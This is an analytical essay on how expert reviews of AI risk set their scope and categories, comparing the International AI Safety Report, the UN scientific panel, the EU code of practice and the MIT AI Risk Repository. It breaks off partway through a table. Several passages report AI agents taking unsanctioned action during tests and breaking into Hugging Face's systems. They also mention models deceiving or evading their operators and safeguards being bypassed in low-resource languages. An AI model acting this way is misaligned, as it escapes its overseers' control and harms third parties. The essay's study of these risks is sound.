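# How expert reviews classify AI's societal risks and weigh present harms against catastrophe

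## What expert reviews of AI risk do

In an expert review of AI risk, specialists summarize what researchers know about the harms that artificial intelligence does, or might do, to society. They judge how likely and serious those harms are, and usually describe what could reduce them. Governments back two of the best-known reviews. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February 2026, originated at a summit of world leaders. A United Nations panel of 40 scientists released its first findings in July 2026. Other reviews come from universities and from bodies that write rules for companies.

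The same review may cover both a biased screening program that rejected a job applicant last week and a weapon that nobody has built yet. People disagree about which kind of harm deserves more attention, partly because they use terms differently.

### The basic terms

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives almost the same definition (European Commission, *Article 3*). For example, mopping a kitchen floor is a hazard, meaning an event or activity that could cause harm. The harm is an injury, such as a broken wrist. Probability is the chance that somebody slips before the floor dries, and severity is how bad the injury is, from a bruise to a broken hip. A wet floor carries more risk in a nursing home than in a student flat because the residents are more likely to fall and to be badly hurt.

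The word "combination" leaves open how to combine probability and severity. The simplest way is to multiply them. One chance in ten of injuring 100 people gives an average of ten injuries, and so does one chance in a million of injuring ten million people. But many people would refuse to treat these risks as equal, and the second probability is much harder to estimate than the first. These two problems account for much of the disagreement over how to weigh present harms against catastrophes.

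General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. A chatbot can draft a complaint to a landlord, translate a menu and repair a spreadsheet, whereas a spam filter only filters spam. The category includes large language models and the agents built on them, which are programs that plan and take actions with little supervision. The term is a recent regulatory concept. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the EU's AI Act and finds that three-quarters of the binding instruments in its sample do not define it. Facial recognition and benefit-scoring programs typically do one job each, so reviewers who cover only general-purpose AI will leave out some of the best-known cases of discrimination.

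A present harm is a documented harm that AI is already causing, as when a grandmother wires money to a caller who has cloned her grandson's voice. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. Authors set different thresholds for it, such as more than a million deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic was on this scale, killing tens of millions of people, but the societies it struck recovered. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, such as from a large asteroid impact, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

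"Present" describes a harm's timing and documentation, and "catastrophic" describes its size, so the same type of harm can be both, although public debate often treats the two words as opposites. For instance, criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and a much larger attack of the same sort could be a catastrophe.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The International AI Safety Report attributes systemic risks to the wide use of AI across society and the economy. These risks involve changes in how people behave, how organisations work or how society is structured, as distinct from harms that follow directly from an AI system's capabilities. The report's two examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form and act on their own beliefs and goals. As a hypothetical case, suppose every employer in a small town buys the same hiring software.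 Even if no employer does anything unusual, an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects once is then rejected everywhere in town.

In EU law, "systemic risk" is a legal category for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to, for example, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, its effects must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

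The scientists' definition of systemic risk excludes risks that come directly from AI capabilities, while the lawmakers' definition requires that connection. The International AI Safety Report therefore classifies loss of control as a malfunction, while the EU's code of practice for AI developers classifies it as a systemic risk. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

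Readers who assume that "systemic risk" means the same thing in both texts will misread them. They might read that job losses are a systemic risk and wrongly conclude that EU law obliges AI companies to assess unemployment. Or they might think a sentence about companies' duties on systemic risk concerns slow social change, when its author meant biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues warn of this confusion in a footnote and again in their glossary.

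### Four kinds of document

People cite very different documents as "what the experts found". It helps to know what each kind is capable of establishing.

A government-mandated synthesis summarises existing research. A prominent example is the International AI Safety Report, which involved more than 100 experts and an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Such a synthesis can establish what the evidence published by a certain date (December 2025 for the 2026 edition) supports, where specialists disagree, and which questions nobody has studied properly, but it cannot answer those questions. Although governments mandated the report, its writing team had full discretion over the content, and according to its disclaimer, the supporting governments do not necessarily share its views.

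In a systematic review, researchers search for existing lists of AI risks, extract the entries and compare them, as a team at MIT did for the AI Risk Repository. The comparison can show which risks earlier authors named, which they neglected and how differently they categorized them. It doesn't establish that any of the risks is likely or severe, because ten papers that name the same risk may all be repeating one early guess.

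Where data do not exist, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements, often as probabilities. One form is the Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and may revise their own. A recent Delphi study on AI risk drew on 272 experts. The results are good evidence of what that group believes and how far its members agree, but the experts may be wrong, and a different group of experts might have given different numbers. These kinds of review also overlap. Bengio and colleagues included forecasts that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, so parts of their synthesis rest on elicited judgement.

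Lists of risks written into rules differ from those in expert reviews. The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, developers who sign must compile a list of possible systemic risks from the types in one appendix and pay particular attention to four categories in another. These requirements determine what signatories must examine, but they don't establish that the four categories are the gravest dangers AI poses or that a harm missing from the list is small. Schwab and colleagues note that California attaches duties to "catastrophic risk", a category with no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

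The sentence "experts have identified loss of control as a major risk" could mean that a synthesis found published research on the subject, that many older lists include it, that a panel rated it highly, or that rule-makers told companies to check for it. Only the panel's rating would be a direct judgement of how big the risk is, and it would still be an opinion.

### Informing policy without prescribing it

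The two international scientific reviews deliberately avoid recommending specific policies. The UK Government announced what became the International AI Safety Report in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), promising that it would inform policy without making policy or regulatory recommendations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) mandates an annual report from the UN panel that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

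The statement "Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use" is relevant to policy, since a government weighing a testing law would want to know it. "Governments should therefore forbid release without an outside audit" prescribes a policy. Evidence alone cannot justify that prescription. Somebody also has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, who should pay for the audit, and how far the state should interfere with companies.

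Bengio and colleagues give a similar reason, that policymakers in different places can work from the same scientific foundation and still act on their own communities' values and needs. There is probably also a diplomatic reason. Their advisory panel includes nominees from China, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU, whose governments would struggle to agree on a law but can agree on a summary of research.

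The line between description and advice is not always clear. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that closing the gaps it found requires sustained investment in countries' capacity to shape, evaluate and deploy AI, which is close to advice. Choosing which risks to write about also steers policymakers' attention, even if a review makes no explicit recommendations.

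### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies justify their work by citing what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change faster than evidence about their effects accumulates. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed.

Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of acting too late and of acting too early, which include needless or ineffective regulation. The United Nations panel's short statement emphasizes that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. A government that read only the UN statement would see a stronger case for acting early.

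Several AI developers faced the dilemma in 2025, when their pre-release tests neither proved that new models would help novices make biological weapons nor ruled it out. They released the models with additional safeguards.

A review can also become outdated within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. These events fall short of the scenario Bengio and colleagues had defined, in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control, but their review could not have included this sort of evidence because its cut-off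 was the previous December.

The dilemma affects some risks more than others. Present harms leave evidence as they happen. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, although Schwab and colleagues caution that such monitors give an incomplete picture. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, and the first evidence of it could be the catastrophe itself. Requiring the same kind of proof for both in effect gives priority to present harms.

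### How the question arose

Research on these harms developed in separate communities. One studied fairness, accountability and transparency, and worked on biased algorithms, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power in private hands. Another became known as AI safety. Its early technical agenda, which Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016, concerned unintended and harmful behaviour in badly designed systems. Much of its later work has been about future systems that might cause catastrophes.

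Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this division is a mistake. They suspect many AI safety researchers would agree that their field is about preventing or reducing harm from AI. By that definition, a study of biased algorithms is safety research, yet people in the field often treat it as marginal or as something other than safety research. The boundary affects who collaborates with whom, and whom politicians invite when they want an expert on AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want one field that judges every effort to reduce harm on its merits. Their evidence for the split is the way researchers and organisations talk and act, which shows a tendency but not how strong it is.

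Governments took up the division in November 2023, at the first global AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. The signatories called fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human rights "critically important" issues. They then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

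The text covers both sets of concerns, but not equally. The work programme at the end focuses on frontier risk. For the wider concerns, the signatories mostly welcomed efforts under way elsewhere.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, challenged that emphasis in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she asked whether it is not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm throws an older person off his healthcare plan. The technical term refers to humanity rather than one patient, but her point still holds that "AI safety" should cover the full spectrum of threats, from those to humanity to those to individuals. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants inside the summit also differed over which risks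 should come first, and notes that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms. That is logically true, but it leaves open what happens when money, staff and ministers' time run short.

The summit also commissioned the scientific report, which was deliberately limited to frontier AI. The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025 with a broader remit, which covers opportunities as well as risks but excludes military uses.

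### The steps of a review

Reviewers make much the same decisions in much the same order, whatever their remit. They first decide which risks to cover, because a risk left out at the start cannot be given priority later. Next they sort the risks into categories by a stated rule, which produces a risk taxonomy. They grade the evidence, which may be court records for one harm and a laboratory experiment for another. Then they compare unlike harms, such as lost jobs and lost lives, on one scale, which is difficult.

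People can argue sensibly about which harms should come first only after that. Part of that argument concerns the distraction hypothesis, the testable claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. The last step is to choose mitigations, measures that make a harm less likely or less severe.

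## Deciding which risks a review covers

Suppose a town council wants to know where its roads are dangerous, but tells its consultants to study only the motorway. However good their work is, it won't cover the crossing outside the primary school, so the school will have no figures to support its case when the council divides up its safety budget. The instruction has much the same effect as deciding that schoolchildren matter less than drivers, even though nobody made that decision.

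Every review of AI risk starts with an instruction about which risks to cover, because no team can cover everything. If reviewers leave a risk out, they don't grade the evidence for it or estimate its size, however bad it is. The International AI Safety Report, the UN's scientific panel and the EU's code of practice each set a different scope, and each treats discrimination differently.

### Thirteen risks, then eight

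The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), to which 96 experts contributed, has a section on each of thirteen risks. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has sections on eight. The table shows roughly how many pages each risk got, counting from the first page of its section to the first page of the next.

| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content, scams and other crime | 5 | 5 |
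| Manipulation of opinion and behaviour | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | no section |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Global divide in AI research and development | 4 | no section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | no section |
| Environment | 11 | no section |
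| Privacy | 5 | no section |
| Copyright | 5 | no section |
| Human autonomy | no section | 7 |
| Total | 87 | 51 |

Six topics lost their sections, which had filled 38 of the 87 pages, or 44%. The environment section had been the longest in the report. The new edition is also shorter overall, at 150 pages instead of 210, so ministers are probably more likely to read it. Bengio presents the changes as a way to make the report more useful and accessible.

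Bengio and colleagues disclose the narrower scope in a footnote, which gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the 2025 edition also covered. The footnote doesn't mention the other two dropped sections, one on the gap between countries that can and can't develop AI, and one on market concentration, including the danger that many services depend on one company's model and fail together. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among its topics, though the edition has no section on it. A dropped topic may still come up in passing under another heading, but without its own review of the research.

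The section on open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, moved from the end of the chapter on risks in 2025 to the chapter on risk management in 2026. Its absence from the 2026 risks chapter therefore doesn't mean it was dropped.

The cuts also changed the balance among the remaining risks. Malicious use, which covers the first four rows of the table, takes up 26 pages in both editions, but its share of the pages on risks rose from 30% to 51%. A minister who skims the 2026 edition to see what experts worry about will think more about attackers than a reader of the 2025 edition would have. Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, and the two layouts differ, but a shift this large is hard to attribute to layout.

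Bengio and colleagues now focus on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This change does not replace present harms with future ones, because they note that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm. Scams that use cloned voices are therefore still covered, but hiring programs that turn away qualified women no longer are, although both may already be causing harm.

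### Testing the reasons

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, for two main reasons. Rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower scope complements other efforts, including the UN panel. They cite the Bletchley Declaration in support of their chosen focus. As they acknowledge, its signatories recognised the wider concerns too, so the declaration would have supported either scope.

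Uncertainty is a reasonable basis for choosing topics, but it doesn't explain which ones were kept and which were dropped. Expert synthesis does help an official more on whether an AI agent would resist being switched off than on whether hiring software discriminates, because there is much less evidence on the first question, while the second has studies and court cases. However, the United Nations panel also counts AI's environmental effects among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody measures energy, water and waste in a standard way across the whole life cycle. If uncertainty were the test, the environment should have kept its section.

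The phrase "at the frontier of AI capabilities" doesn't fully explain the choice of risks either. Labour effects stayed and human autonomy gained a section, yet Bengio and colleagues class both as systemic risks, which they say come from wide use of AI rather than directly from what a system can do. The frontier does matter to both, since more capable models will replace more workers and win more of people's trust. But it also matters to the environment and privacy, because more capable models have tended to need bigger data centres, and an agent with access to someone's inbox threatens privacy in ways that a simple chatbot doesn't. The rule explains the loss of bias fairly well, since a crude program can discriminate as badly as a sophisticated one. It explains little about the loss of the environment and privacy, so Bengio and colleagues must have relied on judgement as well.

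The last reason, complementing the UN panel, is the most practical and the easiest to check, but the dates raise some doubt about it. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and the General Assembly created the panel that August, though governments had agreed on the idea in 2024. When Bengio and colleagues published the edition in February 2026, the panel had published no assessment, and its first, that July, was explicitly preliminary. However, Bengio is one of the panel's two co-chairs, and two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, so the people dividing up the work were well placed to know what the other body intended.

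By December 2026 the panel had covered some of the six topics and said little about others. The divide between countries and the concentration of AI in a few firms are among its main themes. Privacy appears several times as a human right. The environment gets one dense paragraph and is listed among the evidence gaps and the possible topics for future briefs. The panel addresses biased AI directly in only a few sentences, compared with eight pages in the 2025 edition, and mentions copyright only in passing. Anyone who wants a full international synthesis on bias still has to go back to the January 2025 edition, whose text was completed on 5 December 2024 and is now two years old in a fast-moving field.

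### The UN panel's wider scope

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings, according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

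The preliminary report has seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Most of the panel's domains cover both benefits and harms. The one on health and agriculture deals mainly with how AI can help patients and farmers, and why it so often fails to. The International AI Safety Report leaves out that subject by design.

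Before turning to the domains, the panel sets out eight general findings. One is that AI agents change the problem of governance, and the panel lists loss of control first under that heading. Another is that AI is transforming human rights, including children's rights, and this finding also covers non-discrimination. Three more, the most on any one theme, concern unequal access: few actors can build the most capable models, the inputs and benefits of AI are uneven across countries and languages, and poorer countries lack both access to AI and influence over how it develops.

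The panel's executive summary begins its description of risks with harms that people already suffer, such as sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter vulnerable users. The next paragraph opens with "Looking ahead" and turns to outcomes that may be catastrophic. The summary then covers how unequally risk is distributed across populations and countries. The panel doesn't rank these groups of risks or explain their order. UN News' *‘The science is here’* instead put the warnings in a single list. Documented deaths appear directly above cyberattacks, and the lack of reliable methods for controlling AI comes last.

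In the security domain the panel mixes the two kinds of risk more thoroughly. There it discusses "alignment", the problem of making AI behave in line with human goals and values, and gives bias, deception, flattery and loss of control as examples of failure. On this view, a model that marks down women's job applications and a model that evades its operators have the same basic defect, since neither does what people want. This is close to the single field of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for. The drafters of the EU's code did the opposite, as described below.

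Because the panel's review covers seven domains, each gets only two to four pages, benefits included, which is less than the 2025 International AI Safety Report devoted to bias alone. The panel treats children more fully, with separate points on sexual exploitation and on AI toys, probably in part because its members include Sonia Livingstone, who has spent much of her career studying children's lives online. A panel of 40 people covers what its members know about, and this one has no obvious counterpart to Livingstone for, say, welfare algorithms.

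Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a different complaint about scope, which is that the panel's definition of AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act" leaves out their developers. Salvaggio traces this omission through official definitions from 2019 to 2026 and expects policies built on the report to repeat it. Such a definition affects what counts as a risk, because it makes a harmful chatbot look like a malfunction rather than the result of a company's decision to design and sell it.

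The objection is fair as a criticism of the definition, but less so of the rest of the text. The panel also writes that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, that they largely design their own safety tests, and that legal incentives should push them to build safer systems. Salvaggio acknowledges one such passage, on design and deployment as the main drivers of harm, but argues that much of the report undermines it.

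### What the panel leaves out, and what comes next

The panel says it covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. Its one firm exclusion is military AI, including autonomous weapons, and it interprets this as also excluding chemical and biological weapons where the military is involved. The panel may therefore study how AI could help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not how it could help an army laboratory make the same one.

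Evidence gaps are different from exclusions, though the two are easy to confuse. The gaps are areas the panel has examined without yet being able to reach confident conclusions. It lists seven, including jobs, the environment, the supply chain behind AI and the misuse of biology by non-state groups. Governments can use these gaps to decide which research to fund. An exclusion gives them no information about the risk, so the omission of autonomous weapons does not mean the evidence on them is weak.

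The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) intended its July report as a starting point and announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. According to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Between reports, the panel can issue short thematic briefs. The examples of future subjects it gave in July were the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in areas such as courts and financial markets.

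After two briefs on other subjects, the panel in September 2026 examined a case from that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the brief's definition, people have lost control of an AI system that acts on its own if they can't dependably steer, limit or halt it. Bengio and colleagues had required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The panel's definition is broader because it includes cases where people cannot reliably stop a system but eventually do. Two reports that both cover "loss of control" can therefore include different events.

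The second brief, in November, covered the capabilities countries need to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and can avoid many risks by choosing narrower tools. The summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that users can bypass a model's protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. A review focused on the most capable models in English might miss this safety problem.

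The panel has followed up on loss of control and on unequal access, one from each side of the usual divide between catastrophe and present harms. It has issued no brief on discrimination, which wasn't among the July examples either. This may be partly due to the format. The panel issues briefs on pressing issues as they arise, and a break-in happens on a particular day, with a named victim and headlines. A scoring program that turns down slightly too many people from one district every month produces no such event. Sudden harms will probably keep getting briefs first unless the panel deliberately sets some aside for gradual ones.

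### What the EU's code makes companies look for

Omitting a risk from the EU's code of practice has greater consequences than omitting it from a scientific panel's review. The review's readers lose information, but a company may never test for a risk that the code leaves out, and then there may be no information for a panel to summarise.

The relevant chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. Where discrimination fit in the code changed between drafts.

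In the first draft, in November 2024, the experts listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, a month later, they narrowed the last of these to discrimination that is both illegal and large-scale. In the third, in March 2025, they moved it from the required list to a list of additional risks that companies could consider.

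The final text of July 2025 has four "specified" systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model makes attacks or accidents of this kind easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on a power grid.
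- **Harmful manipulation.** Somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A company that signs must treat all four as risks of every model the chapter covers, even if it thinks one of them, such as cyber offence, is irrelevant to its model. For each risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate the risk, and decide by criteria set in advance whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

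All other risks fall under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Non-discrimination is given as an example, alongside privacy, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. For these five types, the company must list the risks its model might pose and decide which meet the legal definition of systemic risk. Those risks get the same full treatment as the specified four. The company need not consider the rest further, but it must describe how it searched for risks.

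A company about to release a new model that employers will use to sort job applications must consider fundamental rights. In this respect the final text is stricter than the March draft. But the company may conclude that discrimination by this model isn't a systemic risk in the legal sense, and then this chapter doesn't require it to prepare scenarios or run tests for discrimination. The company must consider the risks on the second list, so "optional", as people often call the list, isn't quite accurate, but the company decides whether those risks are systemic, at least in the first instance.

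### The dispute over the list

The March 2025 draft provoked strong objections. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process because it saw nothing in the text to protect reliable information. Other civil society groups argued that making it optional to assess risks to rights meant dropping those risks, because companies racing to release models wouldn't volunteer for extra assessments. That same month, several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission that the drafters were narrowing a law parliament and governments had already agreed.

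Hugging Face had a different criticism of the list. Its policy staff thought the drafters were giving too much weight to speculative dangers and too little to failures that already occur in ordinary use. They also worried about who could take part in testing. A university group or a small developer can check a model for biased answers, but few outside the largest companies can run a serious test of whether it helps with biological weapons.

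The drafters' defence was legal. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Expert help with a pathogen seems specific to those models, but discrimination doesn't, because an old and simple program for sorting job applications can also discriminate. A code that went beyond the Act would also have given companies a good reason to challenge it or not to sign. And the Act covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit under separate duties, although those duties hadn't yet begun to apply when the code came out.

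This is a serious argument, but the Act's text offers the critics considerable support. The definition of systemic risk mentions damage to fundamental rights. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks from these models, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Discrimination also fits the requirement that effects can spread through the businesses that build on a model, since one biased model could underlie the hiring tools of a thousand employers.

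The drafters also kept harmful manipulation on the list. The UN panel reports that developers can adapt even small open models to be as persuasive as the most capable ones. If that is right, manipulation isn't clearly specific to advanced models either. The drafters could reply that they meant only strategic manipulation of whole populations or powerful people, which may well require more capable models. But they could have defined discrimination just as narrowly, and had begun to in the second draft. The legal test alone doesn't seem to explain why they included manipulation and left out discrimination.

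Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The code remains voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it, as Meta chose not to in July 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The second list is therefore more important than it looks, since the AI Office can ask a signatory why it found no systemic risk to fundamental rights. How hard the office presses will strongly affect whether signatories "consider" that risk in a proper study or in a single paragraph.

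### Finding the harms that nobody covers

The three choices have different drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues can cover eight risks in depth, which suits an official who already knows that the question is about cyberattacks or biology, but gives a lopsided picture to one who is still deciding what to worry about. The UN panel is a better guide for that second official because it covers present harms, catastrophes and lost opportunities, though rarely in enough depth to settle an argument. Only the EU's drafters can make a company act, and they had to keep their list short to do so. For a government choosing a single document to start from, the UN panel's is probably the safest, as long as readers don't assume that a risk is small because it is mentioned briefly.

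Each of these choices is defensible on its own. But if every reviewing body narrows its scope on the assumption that another will cover the rest, a harm can be left out of every review even though nobody judged it unimportant.

When reviewers say they are leaving out a topic, a reader can check whether they name another body that covers it. If they do, the reader can look for the topic in that body's document, in both the contents list and the text. Checking the dates also helps, because the other body may not have started work yet.

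Sometimes another body takes up a risk that a review has dropped. Bengio and colleagues dropped the global divide in AI development, and the UN panel has since made it central to its report and devoted a brief to building countries' capacity.

Copyright gets weaker coverage. Bengio and colleagues name it as a topic that only the earlier edition included. The UN panel mentions it twice, once when it calls for legal clarity about training data and once in a list of questions for further study. The EU's code has a chapter on copyright, but it sets out what companies must do to respect the law and doesn't estimate the harm. An illustrator who has lost commissions and wants an assessment of the harm has to go back to five pages in the earlier edition, from January 2025.

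Discrimination by single-purpose programs is harder to trace because different documents leave out different parts of it. A city might use a simple scoring program to choose welfare claimants for fraud checks, and the program might keep choosing single mothers. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report exclude such a program because it isn't general-purpose AI. The UN panel may include it, but general-purpose systems are the panel's main topic. The EU's code doesn't apply to it, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses are law rather than a review of evidence. Researchers have studied programs like this one extensively, and courts have ruled on some of them. But a minister who read only the three international documents might conclude that experts no longer considered such discrimination much of a problem.

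The UN panel's mandate bars it from covering military AI, the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report has no section on the subject. None of the three names another body to assess the risk.

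## Sorting the risks into categories

After a house fire, the fire brigade records how it started, the hospital records who was hurt and how badly, and the insurer wants to know who was at fault. All three describe the same fire, but if the brigade filed its reports by type of burn, it would struggle to find out how many fires start in old wiring.

Once reviewers of AI risk have settled their scope, they need a rule for grouping what may be hundreds of possible harms. The rule affects which risks look alike and who seems responsible for them. It can also affect which risks readers remember, because they tend to forget a harm that has no category of its own.

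### Four rules for sorting

Many reviewers sort risks by mechanism, meaning how AI leads to harm. The International AI Safety Report has three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from wide deployment. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, has nearly the same three. Sorting this way helps most with choosing a kind of response. For example, a bank needs the police and better identity checks when a fraudster uses a cloned voice to rob its customers, but it needs better testing when its own chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate.

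Sorting risks by type of harm puts every loss of privacy in one place, whether a thief or a software bug caused it. This suits a data protection authority, or a charity that speaks for one group of victims, but it doesn't help them much with prevention.

Sorting risks by cause helps engineers look up what might go wrong at each stage of building and deploying a model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, lists sources of risk in the development, training and deployment of general-purpose models.

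The fourth rule is accountability, which means asking whose decisions led to the harm. Courts and legislators need to know this because they can only punish or regulate somebody in particular.

### How MIT's reviewers collected 1,725 risks

The most ambitious attempt to combine the existing schemes is the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed up citations, and asked experts what they had missed. This gave them 17,288 documents (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026).

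The reviewers screened 7,945 of those records. Software that learned from their decisions put the most promising records first, and they stopped when, among other conditions, the last 50 had all been irrelevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Since then they have considered another 122 documents that people recommended to them and added 31, for a total of 74.

The reviewers included only English-language documents that proposed their own classification of AI risks, and the classification had to apply across several industries and places. They left out documents about a single kind of risk. This rule excluded even a long study of bias in hiring software, but not a general list with one line on bias.

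The reviewers then copied out every category and subcategory of risk in its original wording. The resulting 1,725 "risks" are list entries, so the same danger can be counted more than once. For example, a document with the heading "Privacy risks" and a subheading about leaks of sensitive information adds two entries, and the next document that mentions leaks adds at least one more.

Older totals still circulate, such as those for the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in August 2024. *Repository Update* (2025) lists about 770 risks from 43 frameworks for that version. The current figures come from the fourth version, of December 2025, which added nine frameworks. One of these, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, sorts risks by mechanism but gives loss of control its own group, separate from accidents.

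### Who or what causes the risk

Slattery and colleagues noticed that some authors sorted risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do, and that neither kind of list fitted well into the other, so they made two taxonomies. For each, they started with an existing scheme, tried to sort a sample of entries into it, changed the categories where entries didn't fit, and tried again.

The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It has three questions, and every entry gets one answer to each.

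| Question | Answers, with each one's share of entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent: is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers entries that are ambiguous or that fit both answers. If somebody uses a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, the risk is classified as human, intentional and after deployment. This combination was the most common, with 18% of entries, followed by unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment, with 14%.

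For these percentages, the reviewers recorded what each author presented as the cause and did not investigate whether it was correct. In entries on unfair discrimination, authors blamed the AI system 71% of the time and people 13%. Yet people choose the training data and decide to let a program reject applicants. In entries on cyberattacks and weapons, authors blamed people 76% of the time. It seems that writers tend to blame people for attacks and machines for discrimination, which resembles Salvaggio's complaint that official definitions of AI leave out its developers.

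Whether a risk is attributed to humans or to AI depends on how authors describe it. A biased hiring tool counted as an AI risk would have counted as a human one if authors had described it as "a company's careless choice of data". The shares are therefore a weak basis for Slattery and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could address risks attributed to humans by requiring training and those attributed to AI through technical standards.

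### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The domain taxonomy sorts entries by hazard or harm. The table lists the subdomains, with their names shortened, and the share of frameworks that cover each one. The percentages are based on 72 of the 74 documents because the other two contained nothing specific enough to sort.

| Domain | Subdomains | Any of these |
|---|---|---|
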